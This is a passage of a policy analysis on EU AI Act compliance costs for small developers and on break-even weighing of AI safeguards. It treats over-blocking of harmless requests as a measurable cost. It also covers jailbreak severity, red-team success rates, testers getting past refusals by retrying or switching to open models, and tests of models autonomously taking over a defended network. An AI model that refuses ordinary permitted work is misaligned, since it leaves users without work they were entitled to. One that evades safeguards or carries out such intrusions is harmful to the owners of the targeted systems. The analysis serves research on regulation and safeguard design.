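Firms that already test their systems and keep good records would pay less than 17%. Renda and colleagues estimated 11% after allowing for this, but they had little data on what firms already did. They assumed that existing practice could save at most half the cost, and they guessed how well prepared each industry was from its reliance on data. At the levels of preparation they assumed for 2020, firms would save only about 9% of the cost on average, leaving it near 16%. The 11% estimate depends on other industries coming much closer to the IT industry's level of preparation by 2025.

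Other assumptions make the estimate too low for some firms. Experts at the researchers' workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and doubling that rate would raise the estimate from 17% to about 24%. The total also excludes legal fees, which small firms are more likely to pay because they rarely employ lawyers.

### Where the €400,000 comes from

The larger figure is for a firm that has to build a quality management system from scratch. Renda and colleagues based it on two interviews with an expert on health software at Philips, who described a firm with 100 employees launching one medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought these estimates were the most realistic.

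Setting up the system, having it audited and getting the first product approved would cost between €193,000 and €330,050. Running it would cost another €71,400 a year, mostly for one full-time employee. The first-year total is therefore €264,400 to €401,450. The researchers' figures give very different totals for firms in other situations:

| Firm | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| No high-risk system | None of these costs |
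| 100 employees, no quality system, outside audit | €264,400–€401,450 |
| 100 employees, no quality system, checks its own product | €187,300–€287,300 |
| 100 employees, existing quality system, outside audit | €126,750–€183,800 |
| 50 employees, no quality system, outside audit | about €216,000–€319,000 |
| Second product from a firm that has already complied | €13,000–€37,500 |

The third row leaves out all outside audits and reviews. The 2021 study assumed that high-risk systems would need them, but under the final Act most providers of hiring and education software don't. The fourth row is for a firm that already employs someone to run its quality system. The true cost could exceed even the highest figure, which leaves out income lost while a firm waits for approval.

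As with the GDPR, fixed costs are the hardest part for small firms. Renda and colleagues treated half the cost of most items, and all of the yearly running cost, as fixed. Their formula gives a cost of roughly €172,000 to €244,000 for a firm with five employees and an outside audit. This includes hiring a sixth person to handle compliance, which a real firm of that size would probably avoid.

Suppose first-year compliance costs €200,000 for a small firm with €500,000 in annual revenue and for a large one with €50 million. That is 40% of the small firm's revenue and 0.4% of the large firm's. If both normally have a 10% profit margin, the cost is four times the small firm's yearly profit and 4% of the large firm's. In later years, a running cost of €71,400 would take 14% of the small firm's revenue and 0.14% of the large firm's. The small firm would need an investor or a much larger market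 to make the product worthwhile.

Voss (2022), a paper by a member of the European Parliament, makes a similar calculation for a firm with €10 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin, and finds that its profit would fall by 40%. That is correct if the firm pays the full €400,000 in one year. From the second year, the running cost would take about 7% of its profit.

### How the figures spread

Mueller wrote in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, that a typical small or medium-sized firm using a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. The €31 billion in the title is 17.2% of Renda and colleagues' higher forecast of EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025, which was about €182 billion.

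Three of the study's researchers, Laurer, Renda and Yeung, objected to the think tank's figures in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Only high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10% of all systems, have to meet the main requirements. The 17% applies in full only to a firm that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. With both corrections, the study's own five-year total is about €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with certification. The researchers thought the think tank had probably reached €400,000 by adding the highest set-up cost to a year's running cost. They noted that a firm with an existing quality system would pay less.

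The objection is sound, but the 10% figure is a guess. The Commission expected the share to be between 5% and 15%, and it could grow as more employers and schools use AI.

Researchers still repeat the figures without these conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cite the two figures as estimates of what compliance costs. The quoted "up to" is technically correct, but a reader could easily mistake the top of the range for the normal cost.

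### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent evidence on small firms is mostly opinion. *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026), from ACT, a trade group for small developers, describes members' concerns that the high-risk duties were disproportionate. It welcomes the Omnibus but says gaps remain. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026), Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, argues that makers of machines and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules. Both groups know their members' problems well, but they also want lighter rules. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes more specific difficulties, though it also reports what developers say rather than what they did.

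In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (September 2026), Tao, Kahraman and colleagues tested tools instead of asking firms. Compliance checkers are mostly free websites where a developer answers questions about a product and learns which duties apply. The researchers examined 12 of them and ran six invented cases, including a hiring tool and a spam filter, through eight that use questionnaires, producing 48 reports.

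The checkers covered the Act's risk categories fairly consistently but often skipped duties on data, robustness and cybersecurity. Many of their reports didn't establish whether the user was the provider, which determines most of the duties. Their advice often repeated the law without naming a next step. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful only for early orientation and may lead firms to believe wrongly that they comply.

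Compliance checkers can also create unnecessary work. Suppose 1,000 firms use one, 100 of them have high-risk systems, and the checker misclassifies 10% of each group. It flags 90 high-risk systems correctly and 90 others wrongly, so half of the firms it flags don't need to meet the high-risk requirements. The remaining ten firms with high-risk systems wrongly believe they are exempt. The 10% error rate is hypothetical, because the study didn't estimate one for real users.

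One checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. These visits are a form of behavior and suggest that many people are unsure about their duties, but they don't show that anyone changed a product. A better example of behavior is Meta's decision to withhold an advanced model from the EU, which Tao and colleagues mention. Meta did withhold the model, but the reason it gave, regulatory uncertainty, is its own account. A small developer that skipped the EU for the same reason would probably not make the news.

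### Exempting small developers

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, exempts small developers almost entirely. It covers only developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a startup with a hiring app has no duties under it. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties regardless of the developer's revenue.

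The EU AI Act and SB 53 deal with different harms. SB 53 is about catastrophes that only the most powerful models might cause, so exempting small developers gives up little protection. The EU AI Act also covers harms that very small models can cause, such as a hiring app discriminating against thousands of applicants. Exempting the app's developer for being small would remove much of the burden but also much of the benefit.

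A threshold gives firms near it a reason to stay below. Suppose SB 53's heavier duties cost $3 million a year and a developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. Growing from $495 million to $505 million in revenue would earn it an extra $2 million but add $3 million in compliance costs. The developer would be better off staying at $495 million unless it expected to pass $510 million. A fast-growing company would hardly notice, but one with steady sales might split off a business or postpone a deal.

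Yew and colleagues describe other ways to follow the letter of the EU Act while defeating its purpose. A firm could have a person approve each output and then argue that the system isn't autonomous enough to count as AI, or it could claim an exemption meant for research or open-source software. They also note that developers can game limits on computing power. In 2025 they found little documented avoidance, which isn't surprising because the most expensive duties had not yet taken effect.

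The Omnibus lets a firm that grows past 250 employees keep using the simplified documentation form until it reaches 750, but the firm still loses the simplified quality management when it passes 250.

### How to measure exclusion

A firm is a casualty of the Act if it would have sold a harmless product in the EU without the law but doesn't sell it now. Researchers could look for such firms by counting new products. The GDPR studies had trouble finding an unaffected comparison group, but the AI Act treats similar software differently according to its use, which helps. An economist could compare high-risk uses with other uses, inside and outside the EU:

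| New products a year (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| EU, other uses | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| Elsewhere, high-risk uses | 200 | 185 | −15 |
| Elsewhere, other uses | 200 | 200 | 0 |

In the EU, product launches for high-risk uses fell by 40 more than other launches did. Outside the EU, they fell by 15 more than other launches, perhaps because employers everywhere were buying less hiring software. The estimated effect of the Act is the difference between the two, or 25 fewer launches a year.

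The economist should sort products by what they do, not by what their sellers call them. Otherwise, if ten firms relabel their hiring tools as "advice for recruiters" to escape the high-risk category, ten products will seem to disappear and ten new ones to appear. The staggered compliance dates also allow a comparison between providers of hiring software and makers of medical devices with AI components. From December 2027 to August 2028, the software providers will have to comply and the device makers won't yet, although some device makers will have started preparing.

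Small developers' exits from the EU market will be harder to spot, because older systems can stay on sale unchanged. A struggling firm may stop updating its European version long before it closes. Researchers should therefore record closures and the date of each product's last major update in the EU and elsewhere. They should also count firms that shut down separately from those bought by a larger company, since customers may keep the product after an acquisition.

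The basic measure of launch delay is the time between a product's release in, say, the United States and its release in the EU. As with waiting times for vetted access, the calculation has to include products that haven't been released in the EU yet. A comparison with Britain or Switzerland would help to rule out ordinary causes such as translation. Even then, a delay could be due to the GDPR or another EU law, so checking whether high-risk products are delayed longer than other software from the same company is useful.

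Economists can detect firms that stay small on purpose by looking for an unusually high number of firms just below a threshold. If past patterns predict 40 AI firms with 240 to 249 employees and 38 with 250 to 259, but the actual numbers are 50 and 28, about ten firms have probably limited their size on purpose. Other EU rules also use the 250-employee limit, so the prediction should come from the years before the Act or from firms without AI products. This method won't work for SB 53, because so few companies train models as large as those it covers that a cluster below its threshold couldn't be distinguished from chance.

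None of these counts separates unintended burdens from intended ones. If a firm withdraws a hiring tool because it can't stop the tool from discriminating, the Act has worked. Independent testers could run a sample of withdrawn hiring tools and a sample of those still on the market on the same job applications. If the withdrawn tools were just as fair and accurate, the Act probably drove out harmless products.

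Researchers need to start collecting this data well before December 2027. Firms that rush out products to beat the deadline will inflate the number of launches in 2027, so comparing later years with that year alone would exaggerate the fall in launches.

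## Weighing the burden against the risk avoided

Whether a rule is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents, as well as on the refused requests, closed accounts and missing products it causes. This comparison is easiest to make for AI safeguards, because a developer makes the same simple choice, to answer or to block, many millions of times a day.

### When to block one request

Let *p* be the chance that a user will misuse the answer, *H* the harm the misuse would do, and *C* the cost to a harmless user of losing the answer. If the developer answers, the expected harm is *pH*. If it blocks, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*, because only harmless users lose anything that counts. Blocking is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

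*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a block costs a harmless user $1 and misuse would do $9,999 of harm, the developer should block any request with more than one chance in 10,000 of misuse. For a prank that would do $9 of harm, the threshold is one in ten. For a weapon that would do $1 billion of harm, it is about one in a billion.

A developer can therefore be right to block a request that is almost certainly innocent. But the threshold for blocking should vary with the subject, because a developer that uses one threshold everywhere will block too many mild requests or too few dangerous ones. If *C* is $20 instead of $1, the threshold for the weapon request rises about twentyfold, so the developer should answer more borderline requests.

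Nobody knows *p* for a single request, but a developer can estimate it for a band of similar ones. In the earlier example, widening the safety margin blocked 2,375 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stopped. If blocking a harmless request costs $1, the wider margin is worthwhile only if the additional harmful requests it stops would have done more than $2,375 of damage each, on average.

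### From one request to a whole system

A safeguard also costs money to build and run, and some of the people it stops will get the same help elsewhere. The net benefit over a year is:

net benefit = *N* × *b* × *s* × *r* × *H* − *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* × *C* − *K*

*N* is the number of sessions, *b* the base rate of malicious sessions, *s* the share of malicious sessions the safeguard catches, and *f* the false-positive rate. *K* is the fixed cost. *r* is the share of blocked misusers who find no substitute, so 1 − *r* is the share displaced. *H* and *C* are now averages per session.

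The hypothetical service with 100 million sessions a month has 1.2 billion a year, of which 1,200 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions, or 1,140. With a 5% false-positive rate, it also blocks about 60 million harmless sessions. If each of those costs the user $1, the total is about $60 million a year. The benefit then covers the cost if the average blocked misuser would have done at least $52,600 of harm ($60 million ÷ 1,140), assuming the classifier has no fixed cost and no blocked misuser finds a substitute. With a 0.05% false-positive rate, the break-even harm is $526. If half the blocked misusers find a substitute, both break-even amounts double.

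An average of $52,600 is hard to judge because the harm from misuse is uneven. Most of the 1,140 misusers might have achieved nothing, while one might have started an epidemic. For rare disasters, it is easier to work out how much the safeguard would have to reduce the yearly chance of a disaster to justify its burden.

### Break-even analysis

Regulators have long had to decide on rules whose benefits they can't measure. *Circular A-4* (OMB, 2023), the White House budget office's guide for federal agencies, cites an executive order under which agencies should adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs, even though some of both are hard to quantify. When the missing values are important, the standard practice is break-even analysis, which means working out how large the unmeasured benefit would have to be to cover the cost.

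*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) discusses a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the rule's costs exceeded its measurable benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation went ahead anyway, citing the risk to small children, the anguish of parents who run over their own child, and easier parking. It did not carry out a formal break-even analysis, which would have let readers judge whether these other benefits were worth $200 million.

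Sunstein, a law professor who used to run the White House office that reviews regulations, suggests ways to keep agencies from using the method to hide guesswork. An agency should look for a lower or upper bound on the unknown benefit. It can also compare the benefit with something that already has an official value, such as a life saved, which US agencies then valued at about $9 million. That value comes from evidence that people will pay about $90 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death. If the agency can do neither, it should state what it doesn't know and what would have to be true for the rule to be justified.

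The method also works for a cost that nobody has priced. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) describes a project with benefits of $60 million and costs of $55 million that would also kill a thousand sea otters. The project is worthwhile only if an otter is worth less than $5,000. Similarly, if a safeguard prevents $100 million of expected harm a year and wrongly blocks 60 million sessions, it is worthwhile only if a block costs the user less than $1.67 on average.

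*Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) applies break-even analysis to security. About a decade after the September 11 attacks, the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than it had before them. To break even, the increase would have had to prevent 150 attacks a year like the Boston Marathon bombing, which did about $500 million of damage, or roughly one attack every three years like September 11, which did about $200 billion. Mueller and Stewart considered this implausible. They counted 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the country in the 12 years after September 11, and these killed 19 Americans.

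The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget was much easier to justify. It would be worthwhile if it prevented one attack like September 11 every 60 years.

The $75 billion leaves out nearly $50 billion a year in other losses, including the time travelers spend in security lines. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), the same researchers valued airport screening delays alone at $10 billion a year. Counting these losses would raise the break-even number of Boston-size attacks from 150 to almost 250. An analysis of AI safeguards that counted only the developer's spending would make the same mistake of leaving out losses to users.

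Critics can object that there were few attacks because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that most of the known plots were small, and that there were few plots even in the months after September 11, before the new measures were in place. This is reasonable evidence that the spending didn't thwart many bombings, but much weaker evidence about a nuclear explosion in Manhattan, which they say could cost $5 trillion. Preventing one of those every 67 years would cover the whole $75 billion. They think such an attack is very unlikely, but we can't tell how unlikely from a record of small plots.

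Sunstein concedes that break-even analysis is less complete than a full cost-benefit analysis, because people use it when important numbers are missing. It can still show which number people disagree about.

### The 100-million-session example

The calculation for the hypothetical AI service still needs an estimate of how much the chance of a disaster falls. The table assumes no fixed cost and a disaster costing $100 billion, equivalent to about 11,000 deaths at $9 million each. The last column shows the combined risk that the blocked misusers must pose to justify the burden, assuming that half would find a substitute and that blocking removes half the risk.

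| False-positive rate | Cost per wrongly blocked session | Yearly cost to harmless users | Break-even cut in yearly chance of disaster | Risk posed by blocked misusers if half are displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 | $60 million | 0.06 percentage points | 0.12 points |
| 5% | $20 | $1.2 billion | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 0.05% | $1 | $600,000 | 0.0006 points | 0.0012 points |
| 0.05% | $20 | $12 million | 0.012 points | 0.024 points |

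A cut of 0.06 points means preventing one such disaster in about 1,700 years. Someone who thinks AI could plausibly help a terrorist start an epidemic might easily accept that. The second row is much harder to accept. The classifier catches only 95% of misusers, and half of those go elsewhere, so it removes less than half the risk. The yearly chance of disaster without it would have to be at least 2.5%, or one disaster every 40 years from this service alone.

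If each wrongful block costs a user $20, reducing the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.05% without catching fewer misusers would save users almost $1.2 billion a year. A developer that had to pay for its users' losses would spend heavily on a better classifier. In practice, it loses money only when the blocks drive customers away.

The fixed cost hardly matters for a crude classifier but can dominate for an accurate one. If building and running the system cost $10 million a year, the break-even cut would rise from 0.06 to 0.07 points in the first row and from 0.0006 to 0.0106 points in the third, an almost 18-fold increase.

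### Substitutes and the harm a model adds

*H* should include only the harm that the answer adds. If a criminal has a 28% chance of carrying out a $1 million theft with existing tools and a 30% chance with the model's help, *H* is $20,000, not $300,000.

Anthropic uses this principle in its draft severity scale for jailbreaks. One of the scale's four axes, "capability gain", measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools such as vulnerability scanners, public attack kits and comparable AI models. The draft applies it to Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a large advantage. The same finding today scores zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

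Available tools improve quickly. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheaper to run, and their safeguards barely hindered the testing. When DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, the testers tried again.

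The share of blocked attackers with no substitute therefore falls as a model ages. If everyone lacks a substitute for the first six months and only 20% lack one for the next 18, the average over two years is 40%. The developer should then loosen its blocks on older abilities while keeping them on new ones. Delaying attackers is still valuable if defenders use those months to fix their systems. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026. It also tested only cybersecurity, so biology could be quite different.

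If an open model is just as good as the blocked one, legitimate users only have to switch, but the block also prevents almost no harm because criminals can switch too. Hugging Face's security team switched to GLM-5.2 when hosted models refused its requests, and a criminal could have done the same. The tradeoff is worst when criminals know how to switch and legitimate users don't.

Measuring harm relative to other companies' models can understate the benefit of safeguards that every developer adopts. If ten developers offer equally capable models, each can correctly say that its own safeguard achieves nothing because criminals can use the other nine, but if all ten block the same requests, criminals can't use any of them for that purpose. A regulator considering a common rule should therefore assume that all developers will follow it, while a single developer should base its estimate on what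 the others actually allow.

### What a blocked request costs

Researchers can price the time an office worker loses at the worker's wage. At $60 an hour, the invented costs of $1 and $20 correspond to one minute and 20 minutes of work. This method works poorly for a student or a patient, who may not be paid for the time, and for anyone who gives up.

Researchers can also look at what people would pay to avoid blocks. If customers pay $5 more a month for a plan with ten fewer monthly blocks, they value avoiding each block at 50 cents or more on average. Willingness to pay can understate the burden, though, because a poor student may be unable to pay for something that would help a great deal. A drug researcher's willingness to pay also leaves out most of the benefit to future patients.

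A randomized trial would give better evidence. A developer could assign some accounts a slightly wider safety margin than others and compare how much work their users finish. If users with the wider margin had two more blocks a month and spent eight more minutes on the same tasks, each block would add about four minutes. The trial should randomize accounts rather than requests, because otherwise a user could get past a block by trying again. It should also cover only mild requests, because attackers could open many accounts and look for the permissive ones.

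When a blocked request falls back to a weaker model, the user loses only the difference in quality plus any delay. If a full answer is worth $20 and the weaker model's answer is worth 90% as much, the block costs the user $2 before counting any delay. Evaluators need to measure the difference in quality on the kinds of requests the classifier blocks. The difference could look small on an average mix of requests even if the stronger model is far better at the biology or security work that triggers the block.

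Some of the losses from blocking legitimate users fall on people who never used the model. AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. A block that stops such a search may leave a flaw for an attacker to find. If one in 10,000 blocked security sessions would have prevented a $1 million break-in, the average cost of a block rises by $100, far more than the value of the user's lost time.

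### How much risk a safeguard removes

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, usually by having volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for it. To test a safeguard, researchers need three groups. Suppose 25% of volunteers succeed without the model, 40% with an unrestricted model and 28% with the safeguarded one. The unrestricted model adds 15 percentage points to the success rate, and the safeguard removes 12 of them, or 80%. Volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, who can spend months on a jailbreak, so the trial could overstate the safeguard's effect.

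Red-team tests, in which people try to break a safeguard on purpose, often measure the share of attempts it stops. This can be far higher than the share of attackers it stops. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A jailbreak that works on every request is worse, because the attacker can share it. Someone using the system-level formula should therefore check whether *s* describes requests, sessions or people.

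Incident data come from real misuse, but disasters are too rare for the data to show how likely they are. Five years without a disaster would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a yearly chance of up to 45%. It would take about 5,000 years without a disaster to rule out a yearly chance above 0.06%, the size of the smallest reduction that would justify the 5% classifier at $1 per block. Incident data are much more useful for fraud and ordinary break-ins, which happen often enough to compare their rates before and after a safeguard changes, although victims don't report all of them.

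Tests of what models can do are the main evidence about new risks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models took control of it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best model had only just managed to take over a small, weakly defended network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run.

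At that price, an attacker could afford to try many companies. If a break-in costs its victim $5 million and each block costs $1, the 5% classifier in the example would pay for itself by preventing 12 break-ins a year. That seems plausible for a model this capable, unless attackers have a good substitute. At $20 per block, the classifier would have to prevent 240, which would require about one in five of the 1,140 blocked sessions to have otherwise led to a successful break-in.

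The AISI test doesn't show how many real attacks would succeed. The network had automatic protection but no security staff responding to alarms, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test measured what the models could do with their safeguards switched off, so it doesn't show how much risk the safeguards remove.

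A pass-or-fail test can also make progress look more sudden than it is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges that involved attacking real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Both tests show a large improvement, but Irregular's suggests that well-protected real systems can still withstand attacks from these models.

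Any estimate of cyber risk will soon be out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of security tasks that models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year. A break-even analysis from last December could be badly wrong about both the harm from misuse and what defenders lose when a model refuses to help them.

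### Objections to adding up costs and benefits

Almost any safeguard can seem worthwhile if the disaster it might prevent is bad enough. For a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, the $60 million classifier is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance by one in 1.7 million, a reduction too small for anyone to measure. Some people think such outcomes make the arithmetic pointless. Mueller and Stewart call a similar habit in counterterrorism "probability neglect", meaning that officials concentrate on how bad an attack would be and forget how unlikely it is. They also quote the security writer Bruce Schneier's point that worst-case thinking can support opposite policies. Blocking biology questions might prevent an epidemic, but it might also delay a vaccine.

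This reply works against anyone who treats a possible disaster as a sufficient argument, but it works less well when the danger is new. Mueller and Stewart had a decade of mostly incompetent plots to study, and there is no such record for models that appeared this year. They also favor treating a small chance of a large loss like a certain loss of the same average size. That is sensible when a country can absorb the damage, but much less so when it might never recover. Even then, developers should compare safeguards. If two classifiers remove the same risk and one blocks a hundredth as many harmless sessions, that one is better however terrible the disaster would be.

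A total also doesn't show who bears the burden. At $1 per block, 60 million blocks a year spread evenly over 100 million users would cost each user 60 cents. If the same blocks all fell on 60,000 biologists, each would lose $1,000, and probably more, because the blocked requests are part of their work. Economists sometimes deal with unequal burdens by giving some people's gains and losses more weight. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 included such weights. Viscusi, an economist who reviewed the draft, considered them its most problematic part. President Trump has since revoked the executive order that led to the revision, according to EPI's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*.

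Distributional weights usually favor people with low incomes, so they would do little for a well-paid virologist. It would help more to spend some of the money a safeguard saves society on faster vetting for the people it blocks most.

Other critics argue that some refusals wrong a person, however the total burden compares with the risk avoided. Sunstein gives the example of a law that lets people in wheelchairs use public bathrooms without help. Even if they would pay only $200 a year for this, charging them would be absurd, because the law is meant to treat them as equals. A scientist who can't use a model because of their citizenship might have a similar complaint. Sunstein replies that a government has to decide how much to spend on dignity even if it refuses to put a price on it, and that stating a price makes the decision easier to check.

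A developer can also treat fairness as a limit. It could rule out any safeguard that rejects people solely for their nationality, then choose the one with the highest net benefit from the rest. The calculation would show how much net benefit the developer gives up by keeping the limit. Most wrongly blocked requests don't raise this issue. Someone whose question about a computer virus goes to a weaker model has lost some time, but the developer hasn't treated them as less than equal.

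The numbers may also be biased, because developers collect most of them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model an AI company that chooses how much outside inspection to allow and how much to spend on preventing harm. Penalties depend on evidence that the company partly controls, and leaving is expensive for its customers. The company allows only as much inspection as buyers require and does too little to prevent harm. In one example, the chance of harm is 37% with locked-in customers and no independent audits. It falls to 27% when customers can switch more easily, and to zero when independent audits are added.

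Those percentages follow from numbers that Burnat and Davidson picked for illustration, so they aren't forecasts. The model also leaves out harmless users who are refused. If auditors checked only for harm, a company could satisfy them by blocking far too much, just as banks report innocent customers to avoid a fine.

A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to understate its model's danger, while one that sells vetted access has a reason to exaggerate it. Developers should publish the break-even result for a range of values of *H*, *C* and *r*, so that a reader who distrusts their estimates can substitute others.
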